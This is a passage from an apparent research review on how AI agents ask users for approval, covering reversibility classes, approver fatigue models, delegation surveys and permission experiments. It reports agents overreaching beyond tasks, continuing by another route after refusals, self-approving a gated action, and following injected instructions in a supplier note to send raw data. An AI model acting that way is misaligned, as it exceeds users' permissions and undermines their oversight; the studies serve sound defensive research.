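An editable preview is the agent's version of the review screen that iOS used for text messages. Railway already offers a similar preview for project changes. It collects the changes, shows the user the differences, and applies nothing until the user deploys them. One such screen can replace a dozen dialogs, and because it shows the combined result of the steps, the user is more likely to notice if they don't fit together.

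Felt and colleagues preferred trusted UI because it is part of what the user is already doing. A user who asks an agent to email Maria wants the email to be right and will probably read the preview. But if the user asks the agent to fix a website and it previews a change to a database setting, they didn't ask for that step and may not understand it. The database preview has an edit button, so it counts as trusted UI under question 4, yet it interrupts the user just as a dialog does. For agents, letting users alter an action seems a poor reason to expect their attention unless they also care about that action and can tell a good version from a bad one.

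### Narrower classes

The remaining reply is to divide broad tools into smaller classes, as Felt and colleagues advised for phone settings that shared one programming interface. Waghmare and Sufi classify actions by how far someone can reverse them, and each class has a suggested rule:

- Actions with no outside effect run freely.
- Actions that the agent can restore exactly run, and the platform then notifies the user.
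- Actions that someone can make good at a known cost need approval or a budget.
- Actions that are hard to recover from need approval each time.
- Irreversible actions never run without explicit authorisation.

The arguments of a call can move it from one class to another, and a call that the system doesn't recognise goes into the strictest class. An exception should describe a form known to be safe rather than merely check that dangerous words are absent. For example, a database command that begins with SELECT, the usual word for reading data, can trigger a function that changes something.

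This is more precise than one rule for the shell, but it requires a lot of sorting, and people don't agree on the results. Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 tools. When Sufi reviewed a sample with the help of an AI system, 75 of the 148 new ratings matched the drafts and 67 were stricter. Much of the disagreement came from assumptions, such as who counts as an outside observer and whether to allow for possible failures. Many tools come with labels from their makers, such as "read-only" or "destructive", but these led to a different class from the draft in 118 of 481 cases. Neither set of labels is known to be correct, so the figures measure how uncertain the sorting is, not who got it wrong.

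On a phone, one company defined the permissions and could sort them once, but agents use tools from many makers, who can change them. Users will rarely see the sorting, whoever does it, so they will get no warning if a dangerous call is mistakenly classed as automatic.

### Whether approval is worth having

All of these repairs are meant to reserve a person's attention for the few actions that deserve it. They are based on the assumption that a person should decide those cases and will decide them well. Researchers disagree about how far to rely on that assumption.

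Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, argue that people must help decide what an agent may do. They object to relying instead on a second language model to compare each action with the user's request, because requests are too vague to serve as a standard. "Fix this bug" doesn't say which files the agent may change, and "read the file and follow its instructions" authorises whatever an attacker has put in the file. The second model can also be manipulated in the same way as the first. A rule that allows reading only within one folder avoids both problems, because a simple program can check it.

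Their best argument is that some of the necessary information isn't in the request. Only the user knows how much risk is acceptable or which client must never receive a draft. A more capable model might make better guesses about preferences the user hasn't expressed, but they would still be guesses. This argument would hold however much AI improves, although it weakens if the agent has years of the user's correspondence to learn from.

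They also cite industry practice. Of 21 agent systems they examined, 15 asked users to approve actions and none relied on a model to check actions against the user's intent. This is weaker evidence, since companies may keep user approval for legal reasons or because it is easy to build. It may also be going out of date, since a month or two later Michael and Roesner saw the Claude chatbot approve the creation of an email draft by itself, although they had set that action to "Needs approval".

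Wang and colleagues call the approvals that people give now "broken". Repeated prompts wear users out, and "always allow" choices widen an agent's powers with nothing to narrow them again. They answer the objection that human approval can't keep up with agents by pointing to browser warnings about insecure connections, which people once ignored and researchers improved by simplifying them and showing them less often. They want approval for agents to adapt to risk, so that an agent needs no prompt to read a project file but does need one to run a command that changes system files. This is close to the first principle of the 2012 paper. They argue for keeping people in the decision, but this doesn't have to mean more dialogs, because they also count rules and limits set in advance as human participation.

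Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, are more doubtful about what approval adds. They sort agents into five levels by the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. An approver signs off consequential actions and helps when the agent is stuck, while an observer can only watch or switch the agent off. Suppose a safety test measures whether agents can earn money on their own. An agent with an observer succeeds, and an agent with an approver fails only because it stops for a signature. Feng and colleagues argue that the two agents carry similar risks if a user can supply that signature with "a simple approval".

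An approver who reads requests and sometimes refuses them is a real barrier, but one who always clicks "yes" only adds a delay of a second or two. Feng and colleagues treat how to prevent this rubber-stamping as an open question, and they recommend the approver level for work with many low-stakes decisions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that a person has to be able to see independently what the agent is doing. On this view, we can't infer much about safety from the number of actions in a table's dialog row until someone has measured how often people refuse the bad ones.

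Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, offers a model of how an attentive approver becomes an inattentive one. After ℓ reviews, the chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

where C is the reviewer's capacity. Up to that point the reviewer catches everything. Each further review then lowers the chance by two percentage points, until it reaches a floor of 20%. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches half of the dangerous actions at the 50th review and one in five from the 65th. At the illustrative rate of 32 dialogs an hour, that takes about two hours.

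Turan applied the model to 125 actions by coding agents, which a language model and some fixed rules had scored for risk. If the system asks about too few actions, dangerous ones run without review. If it asks about too many, the tired reviewer approves them. In the simulation, the safest policy always fell short of asking about everything:

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to ask about | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the system asks about all |
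|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan states that this is a simulation and that the result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire. The percentages also don't transfer to ordinary work. Turan labeled 83 of the 125 actions dangerous, so asking about 64% of all the actions means asking about roughly as many as were dangerous. In everyday use, where most actions are safe, the best share to ask about should be much lower.

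The assumed decline may also be too steep. In the experiment by Vance and colleagues, people still rejected 55% of the risky apps after about 70 identical warnings, well above the model's floor of 20%. But those warnings were spread over three weeks, which gave people time to recover, whereas an agent could produce 70 dialogs in an afternoon. These two sources are not enough to predict how often a real reviewer would still reject risky agent actions after repeated prompts.

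If capacity is limited, an attacker can also use it up. In Turan's simulation, the attacker hides one malicious action behind a stream of routine ones. When the system asked about 88% of routine actions, a stream of 50 gave the attack a 40% chance of success. When it asked about 26%, the attack failed until the stream reached about 100 routine actions.

The five questions assign each action a mechanism without accounting for how many other dialogs the user has already seen that day. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes setting a maximum number of reviews per person for each level of risk. When the queue exceeds that maximum, the organisation has to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or find more reviewers. It should also slip known errors into the queue from time to time and count how many the reviewers catch.

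## What people say they would let an agent do

Felt and colleagues could use the 99-risk survey to separate annoyances from serious harms on phones. Nobody appears to have published a comparable survey for agents, in which a large sample of the public rates the severity of many agent actions. Researchers have instead asked people which permissions they would grant, which data they would share and which tasks they would hand over.

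### What software practitioners allow and refuse

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Larissa Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, most of whom used AI agents every day. The researchers turned the recurring answers into a questionnaire and received valid responses from 115 other practitioners, recruited through professional contacts, Reddit and social networks. The 107 who had noticed agents asking for permission, or were unsure whether they had, chose from lists which requests they were more likely to grant than others, which they were less likely to grant and which they would never grant.

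| Permission | Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | More likely to grant | 98.1% |
| Deleting files | Less likely to grant | 69.2% |
| Access to sensitive data | Would never grant | 61.7% |
| Access to email or other personal information | Would never grant | 58.9% |
| Root access, which gives full control of the computer | Would never grant | 56.1% |
| Deletion | Would never grant | 23.4% |

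These percentages come from different questions, so they don't form a single scale. Nearly all of the 107 respondents were more willing to grant read-only access than other access, but at least 64 of them also said they would never grant access to sensitive data. A class called "reading" would therefore be too broad to grant automatically.

The circumstances of a request mattered about as much as the type of action. Of the respondents, 82.2% were more likely to agree if the agent worked in a controlled or isolated environment, such as a sandbox that keeps its mistakes from affecting the rest of the computer, and 81.3% if the access had clear limits. A request that didn't fit the task put off 67.3%, almost as many as deletion did. Phone users had also objected most often to requests that seemed irrelevant to an app's purpose, as contextual integrity would predict.

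Interviewees also considered whether they could undo an action. One relied on backups and version control to recover from an agent's mistakes, but still questioned requests to delete things and preferred to carry out justified deletions personally. With all four of the 2012 mechanisms, the software performs the action once it has permission. People who use agents can also take the dangerous step themselves and leave the rest of the job to the agent.

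Some of the interviewees' complaints were about agents that had permission for what they did. One person gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, and it changed others as well. Another person refused several requests, and the agent stopped asking and continued by a different route. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the same objection applied to the new route. Salerno and colleagues suggest letting users say whether they are refusing a single action or ruling out a whole approach.

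### Sharing personal data with an assistant

People who work in software may be unusually cautious, and they were mostly thinking about coding. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied a more general assistant. The researchers recruited 205 American adults through Prolific, a recruitment site for online research, and excluded two for invalid responses. Participants imagined training a personal assistant to handle requests such as booking a flight. In 20 of the questions, they decided which data it could share with which tools. Their options were to share always, share this time, refuse this time or never share. In five of these questions, the assistant also asked for data it didn't need.

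On average, participants chose "always share" for 34% of the data and "never share" for 11%. For the remaining 55%, they wanted the assistant to ask again next time, which would leave the decision with them but produce a lot of prompts.

Participants chose "always share" 56% of the time when the request was about entertainment but only 22% when it was about finance. These subjects are still too broad to serve as approval classes, because answers can vary widely within a single subject. For travel, participants chose "always share" 44% of the time when the tool was a calendar and 18% when it was online storage, where the assistant would find passport scans and visa records.

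Participants disagreed most about sensitive items such as account credentials and driving licence numbers, splitting almost evenly between sharing and refusing. They agreed most about harmless items such as music listening history. In the survey on wearable devices, by contrast, respondents agreed most about the worst outcomes. The results are compatible because the questions differ. Almost everyone would be upset if an app shared their bank details without asking, but people can reasonably disagree about whether to give those details to an assistant that needs them to file a tax return.

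Participants were also poor judges of what the assistant needed. When they wrongly believed that it needed a piece of data, they shared it about 78% of the time. When they correctly believed that it didn't, they still shared the data 38% of the time. They also withheld a child's name in 65% of cases and passport information in 54%, though tasks often depended on such details.

Wu and colleagues conclude that people become less willing to grant permissions when an agent makes mistakes. In their study, 82.8% of participants chose "always share" at least once on questions where the assistant asked only for necessary data, compared with 74.4% on questions where it also mistakenly asked for unnecessary data. Some of this difference could be because there were 15 questions of the first kind and only five of the second, which gave participants more chances to choose "always share" on the first kind.

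### Predicting the next choice

Wu and colleagues then tried to predict these choices, so that an assistant could ask less often. Their system gave a language model the user's earlier decisions, some background information, and predictions based on other users who had made similar choices. It was tested only on the "always" and "never" answers and matched 85.1% of them. A program that always shared would have matched 69%.

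With no earlier decisions from the user, the system was right 66.9% of the time, slightly less often than if it had shared everything. When it also had the user's decisions on one to four earlier requests, its accuracy rose to 77.7%. Even with the full history, it would have shared 15% of the data that participants had said never to share. When the researchers kept only its most confident predictions, accuracy rose to 94.4%, but the user would have had to decide roughly three-quarters of the requests.

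A better language model may not make up for missing information about a person's earlier choices. In *PrivacySIM*, Flemings and Annavaram (2026) tested how well nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, could predict the answers of 1,000 people from five studies, including the one by Wu and colleagues. The models received information about each person's experience with AI and attitudes to privacy, and in some studies age or education, but none of the person's earlier choices. The best model matched 40.4% of the answers. Most questions had four or five options, so this score isn't comparable with the 66.9% for a choice between sharing and refusing. Larger models and longer reasoning made almost no difference, which suggests that the models were limited more by missing information about the person than by ability.

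### Tasks the public would hand over

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a broad public survey. Between April and July 2026, the researchers surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI. The survey covered 45 everyday tasks in nine areas of life. Each person rated how much of one task from each area they would want an AI system to do, from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire task), assuming the system could do all of it.

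Travel (2.40) and communication (2.37) had the highest averages, and mental health and emotional support had the lowest (1.51). The other six areas were between 1.93 and 2.26. Personal finance averaged 2.07, but answers were divided, with 17% giving the AI the whole task and 19% giving it nothing. Although communication scored high, 59% of software practitioners would never let an agent see their email or other personal information. Practitioners who had coding in mind would have seen little reason for an agent to read their email, but an assistant can't answer letters without seeing them.

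Creative work scored almost the same as physical health in this ranking (1.93 and 1.95), although a bad poem does less harm than a wrong diagnosis, so the ranking does not measure danger. People may want to write their own poems because they enjoy it, and participants who worried that automation would make life less fulfilling wanted less of it.

Trust in the agent was the strongest predictor of how much people would let it automate. Each additional point of trust on a five-point scale went with about half a point more automation. Concern about privacy did not predict the amount of automation once the statistical model included trust and the other factors. Privacy may still matter to these decisions, because worrying about their data may make people trust the agent less, and the model would count that as an effect of trust.

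Participants who wanted at least some automation also described how the AI should do the task. Wheeler and colleagues report that people often favoured "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work and a person keeps control of the important decisions. One participant wanted an agent to arrange appointments but "ask for my approval before confirming". But only 8.8% of the 2,156 usable answers included an explicit request to review, approve or override what the AI did. The question didn't mention approval, so some people may have wanted it without saying so, but the answers can't show that most did.

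Opinion polls measure attitudes to oversight more directly. YouGov found that 65% of Americans definitely would not let AI fly their passenger plane without human review, and 55% definitely would not let it represent them in a legal dispute without such review. Negotiating the price of a major purchase was among the most acceptable tasks, but only 28% were willing to let AI do it without oversight. In another survey, published by YouGov, 81% of likely users of AI agents would not be comfortable with an agent spending more than $100 without authorisation, and 48% would not allow more than $25. These answers are unusually easy to turn into a rule. A platform that let agents spend up to $100 by default would exceed the limit that many of these users want.

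### Sorting phone actions by their consequences

Surveys of whole tasks provide little information about individual steps, such as the tap that places an order. In *From Interaction to Impact*, Zhang, Schoop and colleagues (2024) studied these steps in mobile apps. They drafted categories for the consequences of an action and revised them in four workshops with 12 experts on language models, AI safety and phone interfaces. The final version had 10 general categories and 35 specific ones.

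The draft had three types of reversibility, which the workshops expanded to five:

- The user can undo the action in one step, such as switching off dark mode.
- Undoing it takes several steps, such as restoring an account after proving who owns it.
- The steps work only for a limited time, such as the two minutes in which a messaging app lets people retract a message.
- The difficulty changes as events progress. A customer can simply cancel an order before it ships, but must return the goods afterwards.
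- Only someone else can undo it, for instance when customer service has to restore a deleted account.

The experts also added effects on other people, and whether the user can tell that an action has worked. Someone who tries to turn off a garden watering system by phone may not learn that the command failed until the water bill arrives, and until then an undo button is little use to them.

Fifteen participants recorded 250 actions in popular iPhone apps, looking for ones that they would not want an agent to perform by itself. A team of 16 trained annotators rated the impact of each action. They rated it "minimal" if an agent could do it without confirmation, "moderate" if they would want to confirm it or see a summary first, and "significant" if they would want to do it themselves. Of the 209 usable recordings, they rated 27% minimal, 49% moderate and 24% significant. These shares don't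 show how common risky actions are, because the participants were looking for them. The annotators also rated samples from two existing collections of phone tasks, which consist mostly of browsing and searching. They rated 8% of the sampled actions in one and 2% in the other as moderate or significant.

This scale is close to a set of approval classes. Two annotators gave the same impact rating 95% of the time, but about 85% of all the actions they labelled were minimal, so they would often have agreed by chance. They agreed on reversibility only 55.5% of the time. Some of these disagreements may have been about how many steps an undo would take, which wouldn't change the answer to "Can the user undo the action with minimal effort?" Still, designers can't assume the answer will be obvious.

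Zhang and colleagues also tested whether language models could predict the impact ratings. The best, a version of GPT-4 that could see the screen, was right 58% of the time, compared with 49% for always answering "moderate". It often overestimated the impact. For example, it rated clearing a calculator's empty history as significant. Current models are far more capable than those of 2024, so these scores are out of date, but there seem to be no newer ones on the same test.

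More recently, *SEAM* (2026) measured what agents do. In one of its tests, a model took the harmful action in 73% of runs without reasoning first and in 18% with its reasoning set to high. According to the paper's subtitle, computer-use agents "know the harm between screens, and commit it anyway". If so, a model could become good at rating impact and still fail to stop, which is a reason to have separate software enforce the approval classes.

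### How the questions differ from those of 2012

| Study | Who answered | What they judged | What they had to say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt, Egelman and Wagner | 3,115 smartphone users | 99 things an app might do without permission | How upset they would be |
| Salerno and colleagues | 107 software practitioners | Types of access, and the circumstances of a request | Whether they would be more likely, less likely or never willing to grant it |
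| Wu and colleagues | 203 American adults | Data an assistant might share to fulfil a request | Whether to share it, and whether to ask again |
| Zhang and colleagues | 16 trained annotators | Recorded actions in phone apps | Whether an agent could act alone, should confirm first or should leave it to them |
| Wheeler and colleagues | 289 American adults who had used AI | 45 everyday tasks | How much of the task AI should do |

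The 2012 survey had more than ten times as many participants as any of the others, which helps when ranking a long list. Wheeler and colleagues averaged fewer than 60 answers per task and considered this too few to compare individual tasks reliably.

The questions differ even more than the samples. The smartphone users judged an event that had already gone wrong, so they rated only its severity. Someone deciding whether to let an agent delete files also considers how useful that would be, how likely a mistake is and whether there is a backup. These answers cover more than the 2012 ratings did, but a designer can't tell which concern led someone to refuse. They may also go out of date quickly. If agents become more reliable, people will probably let them do more, even though losing the only copy of a file will be as upsetting as before.

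Other researchers have worked on parts of the problem. *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025) has ratings for many uses, such as letting AI make hiring decisions without human review, but each use would involve many separate actions. For *The Perils of Agency* (2026), interviewers asked developers to rank the risks of their own agents by importance, but developers may rank them differently from the people who would be harmed. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) proposes a severity scale for actions that agents have carried out, to help decide whether a system is ready for release. It separates severity from the kind of harm, since a privacy problem can range from a draft the user can still delete to a disclosure nobody can take back. A survey of users would need the same distinction, because people can't judge how bad an outcome is from the word "privacy" alone.

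### Stated choices and actual ones

As on phones, what people say in a survey may not match what they do at a prompt. Participants in the study by Wu and colleagues had no real data at stake and had just answered questions about their privacy concerns, which were meant to make them more cautious. Flemings and Annavaram found that people's experience with AI often predicted their answers better than their stated attitudes to privacy did. In Yan's experiment, people explicitly approved most of the agent's overreaching actions.

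The software practitioners' accounts of their own habits also seem inconsistent. About 70% said they pay close attention to permissions, but only 48% said they read the requests carefully. A third (33.6%) said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. A third (also 33.6%) said they had become less careful over time, which Salerno and colleagues think is probably an underestimate. People may not notice the change, and those who do may not want to admit it. One interviewee said careful checking defeats the purpose of a fast agent if "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another described reading nothing when a deadline was three hours away.

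Records of real decisions would avoid the problem of faulty self-description, but Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect tiredness or a deadline rather than what the person wants. Wu and colleagues trained their prediction system on choices that people had made in order to train an assistant. If a deployed version learned from everyday clicks instead, it could mistake a user's habit of approving everything for a preference and stop asking for approval.

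## Experiments on approval classes

Surveys record which actions people want to control, but protecting people also requires software to sort real tools into classes and users to set sensible rules for each class. Yan tested both steps in August 2026, with classes based on an action's consequence: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, or reading private information. The user sets a standing rule for each class. "Allow" lets the agent go ahead, "ask" makes it stop for a decision, and "never" blocks the action.

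### Sorting tools by consequence

Many agents use tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. Each tool's maker supplies a name, a description and a list of accepted inputs, and no central authority checks that these are accurate. Yan collected 538 such tools and chose 120 for the test, deliberately including ambiguous and high-stakes ones. Three people independently labelled what each tool can do, how sensitive its data is, and whether it affects other people, money or the physical world.

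The three agreed closely, scoring 0.88 and 0.89 on scales where 1 is perfect agreement. Zhang and colleagues' annotators agreed much less often about how reversible a phone action was. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but people plausibly find "Does this delete something?" easier to answer than "How hard would it be to get back?" The easier question is also a weaker guide to harm, since "spends money" covers both a bus fare and a house deposit.

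Yan then had a language model, Claude Sonnet 5, label the tools from the same descriptions. A tool can have several labels, because a program that creates a document might also email it. On 100 tools not used to refine the model's instructions, the model matched the full set of human labels for what a tool does 69% of the time and the main label 90% of the time. A search for words such as "delete" matched the main label for 78% of all 120 tools but the full set for only 43%, so the model's advantage was largely in identifying less obvious consequences.

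Yan simulated a "never" rule for each type of action to see how the model's labeling mistakes would affect a user's rules. The rules failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have stopped, and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. When the system referred low-confidence labels to the user, the misses fell to 11%, but unnecessary interruptions rose to 7%. This safeguard did little because only three of the 120 tools fell below the confidence threshold, even though the model gave five of ten difficult tools different action labels across repeated runs.

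Yan chose hard cases, so the error rate for ordinary tools may be lower. But Yan tested only honest descriptions, and a malicious maker could describe a dangerous tool as harmless or hide instructions to the model in the description. The model also labelled each tool once, without looking at the details of individual calls, so it could not tell a safe shell command from a destructive one. Yan concludes that such a sorter is not reliable enough to be a security boundary by itself.

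### One day with three designs

For the user experiment, Yan assigned every action to its class by hand, so sorting errors could not affect the result. The 113 participants were Americans who did not work in the software industry. Each supervised an imaginary assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions, which took about 11 minutes. The assistant had to tidy an inbox and calendar, get the user to the airport and finish the plans for a trip.

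Eleven of the actions, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport, were necessary for those goals. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond the task. The assistant tried to buy a lounge pass and travel insurance, phone the airport, announce the trip publicly, permanently delete an old work timesheet, and read the user's bank transactions and private messages.

Yan compared three ways of handling permission:

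- The approval group allowed or denied every action.
- The review group decided only the actions that a language model had referred to them. The model had judged each action against the task before the study began. It let eight run and referred ten, including all seven overreach actions.
- The rules group set one standing rule for each of the four classes before the day started. Five routine actions, such as searching the inbox, fell outside the classes and ran automatically.

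The first two resemble what Michael and Roesner found in commercial agents, where a model's review was often the only alternative to constant permission requests.

| | Approval group | Review group | Rules group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time spent on permissions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

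The rules group had the weakest protection. After statistical adjustment, it blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the approval group (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than the review group (3.2 to 25.8). Only the gap with the approval group remained significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. Most necessary actions went through in every group, so the approval group did not get its better result by refusing everything.

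Rules also saved less effort than the drop in prompts suggests. The rules group saw about seven fewer prompts than the approval group, but five of those were for the routine actions that Yan had left outside the classes, and the participants' own rules removed only about two. The rules group spent about 98 seconds answering prompts and most of their remaining time setting rules, so their total time was not reliably shorter than the approval group's. Rules would probably save more time over a longer period, because users set them once and answer fewer prompts every day.

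### Why "ask" settles nothing

Participants in the rules group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Sixteen of the 35 people chose "ask" for all four classes.

An "ask" rule only postpones the decision, so it is less cautious than it sounds. The user gets the same prompt that the approval group saw, and the protection depends entirely on the answer. A "never" rule blocks the action whatever the user thinks later, and an "allow" rule removes the prompt.

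The 35 participants faced 245 overreach actions between them. "Never" rules blocked 31 and "allow" rules let 15 run. The other 199 went to a prompt, where participants approved 133 and refused 66. In total, 148 overreach actions ran, most of them with the user's explicit approval. The few firm rules worked fairly well, blocking about twice as many overreach actions as they allowed.

The rules group approved every one of the seven actions more often than the other groups did:

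| Overreach action | Approval group | Review group | Rules group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Buy $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Announce the trip publicly | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
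| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

The rules group blocked less overreach than the approval group because of how people answered the prompts. If the rules group had approved each action at the same rate as the approval group, it would have blocked about 61% of overreach, roughly the same as the approval group.

Selection explains part of the difference in the table. Ten people chose "never" for private data and saw no prompts about it, so the people who did see those prompts were probably more permissive. But selection can't explain the group's weaker protection overall, because the 39.6% includes everything "never" rules blocked. Haste probably doesn't explain it either, since the rules group spent about nine seconds on each prompt and the approval group about eight. Perhaps people who had set rules assumed the system was already protecting them, but Yan did not ask participants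 for their reasons.

### Reluctance to commit

Before the simulated day, all participants answered two questions about each class, and their answers help explain the preference for "ask". For spending, sending and deletion, one question described an action that served the user's request and the other described an action the user hadn't asked for. Both private-data questions described access the user hadn't asked for. When people in the rules group answered the two questions about a class differently, they chose "ask" as their rule in 53 of 66 cases. This makes sense, because "allow" would have been too loose for one example and "never" too strict for the other.

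But even people with a firm view often did not make it a rule. In 22 cases a participant answered "never" to both examples or "allow" to both, and only 11 of those answers became the matching rule. Private data is the clearest case. Every private-data action that day was overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked two of the seven overreach actions without stopping anything useful. Ten people chose that rule and 23 chose "ask". They could not know in advance which actions would come up, so keeping the decision open may have seemed reasonable.

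The rules group also approved 24 of the 56 prompts they saw about overreach of a kind they had said the assistant should never do by itself. They may have changed their minds once they saw a specific case, but the wording had also changed. The earlier question described an assistant that decides to read private messages "which you didn't ask it to touch", while the prompt said only "Read your private messages", so participants had to remember the task to recognise the overreach. All three groups saw the same wording, so it can't explain the difference between them, but it may have raised approvals in every group.

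### Feeling in control

Participants in all three groups reported a high level of control. None of their ratings of effort, uncertainty, understanding or willingness to use the system differed reliably between the rules group and the others. The rules also didn't match people's earlier preferences more closely than the model's review did.

Each prompt gives the user a real decision, and making decisions feels like control even when the decisions are bad. Participants also gave their ratings before seeing a final list of everything the assistant had done. A company that relied on satisfaction surveys could therefore conclude that its permission system was working when it was stopping less than half of the overreach.

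People who supervise coding agents show a similar gap. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent whose code was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes wrong in a way that passed the available checks. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while remaining highly confident, sometimes because they ran only generic checks that could not have revealed them. In earlier interviews with 12 AI users, one person recalled that an invented citation "snapped me out of it". Users get no such signal from overreach they have approved, because the action succeeds and nothing looks broken.

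### What the experiment can't separate

Yan compared three complete designs that differed in when people made decisions, which actions they were asked about and whether they had set rules beforehand. The experiment therefore can't show that writing rules makes people more permissive. To test that, researchers could show everyone the same prompts and have only half the participants write rules first.

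Participants also joined the groups at different times, because Yan first assigned people at random and then recruited more for the rules group alone, which was smaller. This does not seem to have caused the result. Among the people recruited before the change, the rules group (16 people) blocked 25 points less overreach than the approval group and 19 points less than the review group, both larger gaps than in the full sample.

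The simulated day is a more serious limitation. Participants couldn't lose money or messages, so they may have approved things they would refuse in real life. But 18 actions are too few to tire anyone, and people could become less careful in real use. Turan, who simulated a reviewer who tires, also says the next step should be a study of real reviewers.

"Overreach" also includes harmless actions. Most people would probably be glad if an assistant phoned the airport to confirm their flight, and nearly all participants approved this action. Excluding it raises the blocking rates to about 68% for the approval group, 60% for the review group and 45% for the rules group, but the order of the groups stays the same and most of the gap remains.

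### Harm and overreach are different problems

These results are evidence against asking users to assign friction to broad classes, because 31 of the 35 people chose "ask" for at least three of the four classes. They are less relevant to the 2012 procedure, in which designers choose the mechanism and users only rate severity. Yan's prompts did not vary with harm, so a participant who chose "ask" for both spending and deletion got the same kind of prompt for $12 of insurance as for a permanent deletion. In the approval group, 12 of 34 people approved each of these actions, and 12 also approved reading bank transactions and reading private messages. A platform that matched friction to harm might let the insurance through with a notice and a chance to cancel, and interrupt the user only for the deletion, but the experiment did not test such a design.

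Even a perfect ranking of harm would not have identified the overreach. The airport ride that the user wanted cost $35, while the unwanted lounge pass and insurance cost $25 and $12. A spending limit of $30 would have blocked the ride and allowed both unwanted purchases. The other classes that contained necessary actions had the same problem. Choosing "never" for all four classes would have stopped all the overreach, but also six of the eleven necessary actions. Rules based on severity can limit the damage from an unwanted action, but a person or program has to compare the action with the task to recognise that it is unwanted.

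The model reviewer made that comparison well. It referred every overreach action to the user as uncertain, along with only three necessary ones. People then approved 46% of the overreach in this group, which is why any of it ran. If the system had refused every uncertain action instead, it would have blocked all seven overreach actions, but also the airport ride and two harmless deletions. These conditions favoured automated review, since the researcher wrote a clear task with clear limits and no attacker was trying to mislead the model. Still, the result shows that human approval can make a correct warning less effective.

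Yan's figures also show how much overreach gets past a confirmation dialog. Even the approval group, which did best of the three, let through about 40% of it. How often people refuse the requests they should refuse depends partly on the information in the dialog.

### Prompts that show more evidence

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, changed the prompt's contents but not the moment of approval. They studied actions that look harmless alone. In their example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both allowed, and only the file's history shows that sending it would break the user's restriction.

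The researchers recruited 80 volunteers through social media and gave each of them one of four kinds of prompt. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, six of them about requests that broke the user's restrictions.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
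| The exact details of the tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The last prompt showed the user's restriction verbatim, the exact file and recipient, and a single statement that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that sending it would pass those rows to the auditor. It did not indicate whether this was a violation. Users could open the recorded events that supported the statement.

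Most of the improvement came from giving people the evidence at all, and the benefit of reorganising it is uncertain. After adjustment, the last prompt reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 points compared with the log, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. For violations that depended on several linked steps, people approved 7 of 30 with either prompt, possibly because one sentence is too short to explain a file that has passed through several others.

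Better evidence also takes longer to read. At 33 seconds each, 20 prompts an hour would take 11 minutes, and people would soon stop reading them. This is a good reason to keep such prompts rare, which is the aim of matching friction to harm. The experiment can't show how well people would do when violations are rare, because half of its requests were unsafe, which gave participants good reason to be suspicious.

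In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied 303 people whose agents had been made to act against them. They reached the compatible conclusion that effective warnings should interrupt the user's work and take little effort to verify.

Hossain and colleagues also tested the program that produces the evidence. It records each tool call, tracks which files came from which sources, and compares the result of a proposed action with the user's restriction. When the program blocked every action that it classified as a violation or could not classify, one agent's harmful actions fell from 52 to 6 in 120 attacks, and it completed 100 of 120 legitimate tasks instead of 104. No person took part in these decisions. The researchers used two small models and scripted attacks, and assumed that the program could observe everything the agent did. When some of the records were missing, the share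 of legitimate tasks completed fell to 77%.

In one variation, the program did not compare actions with the user's restriction, so it could warn only about actions that are sensitive in general. It caught 30 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, compared with 69 when it made the comparison, and its false alarms rose from 5 to 15 in 120 harmless cases.

### Turning one decision into a wider rule

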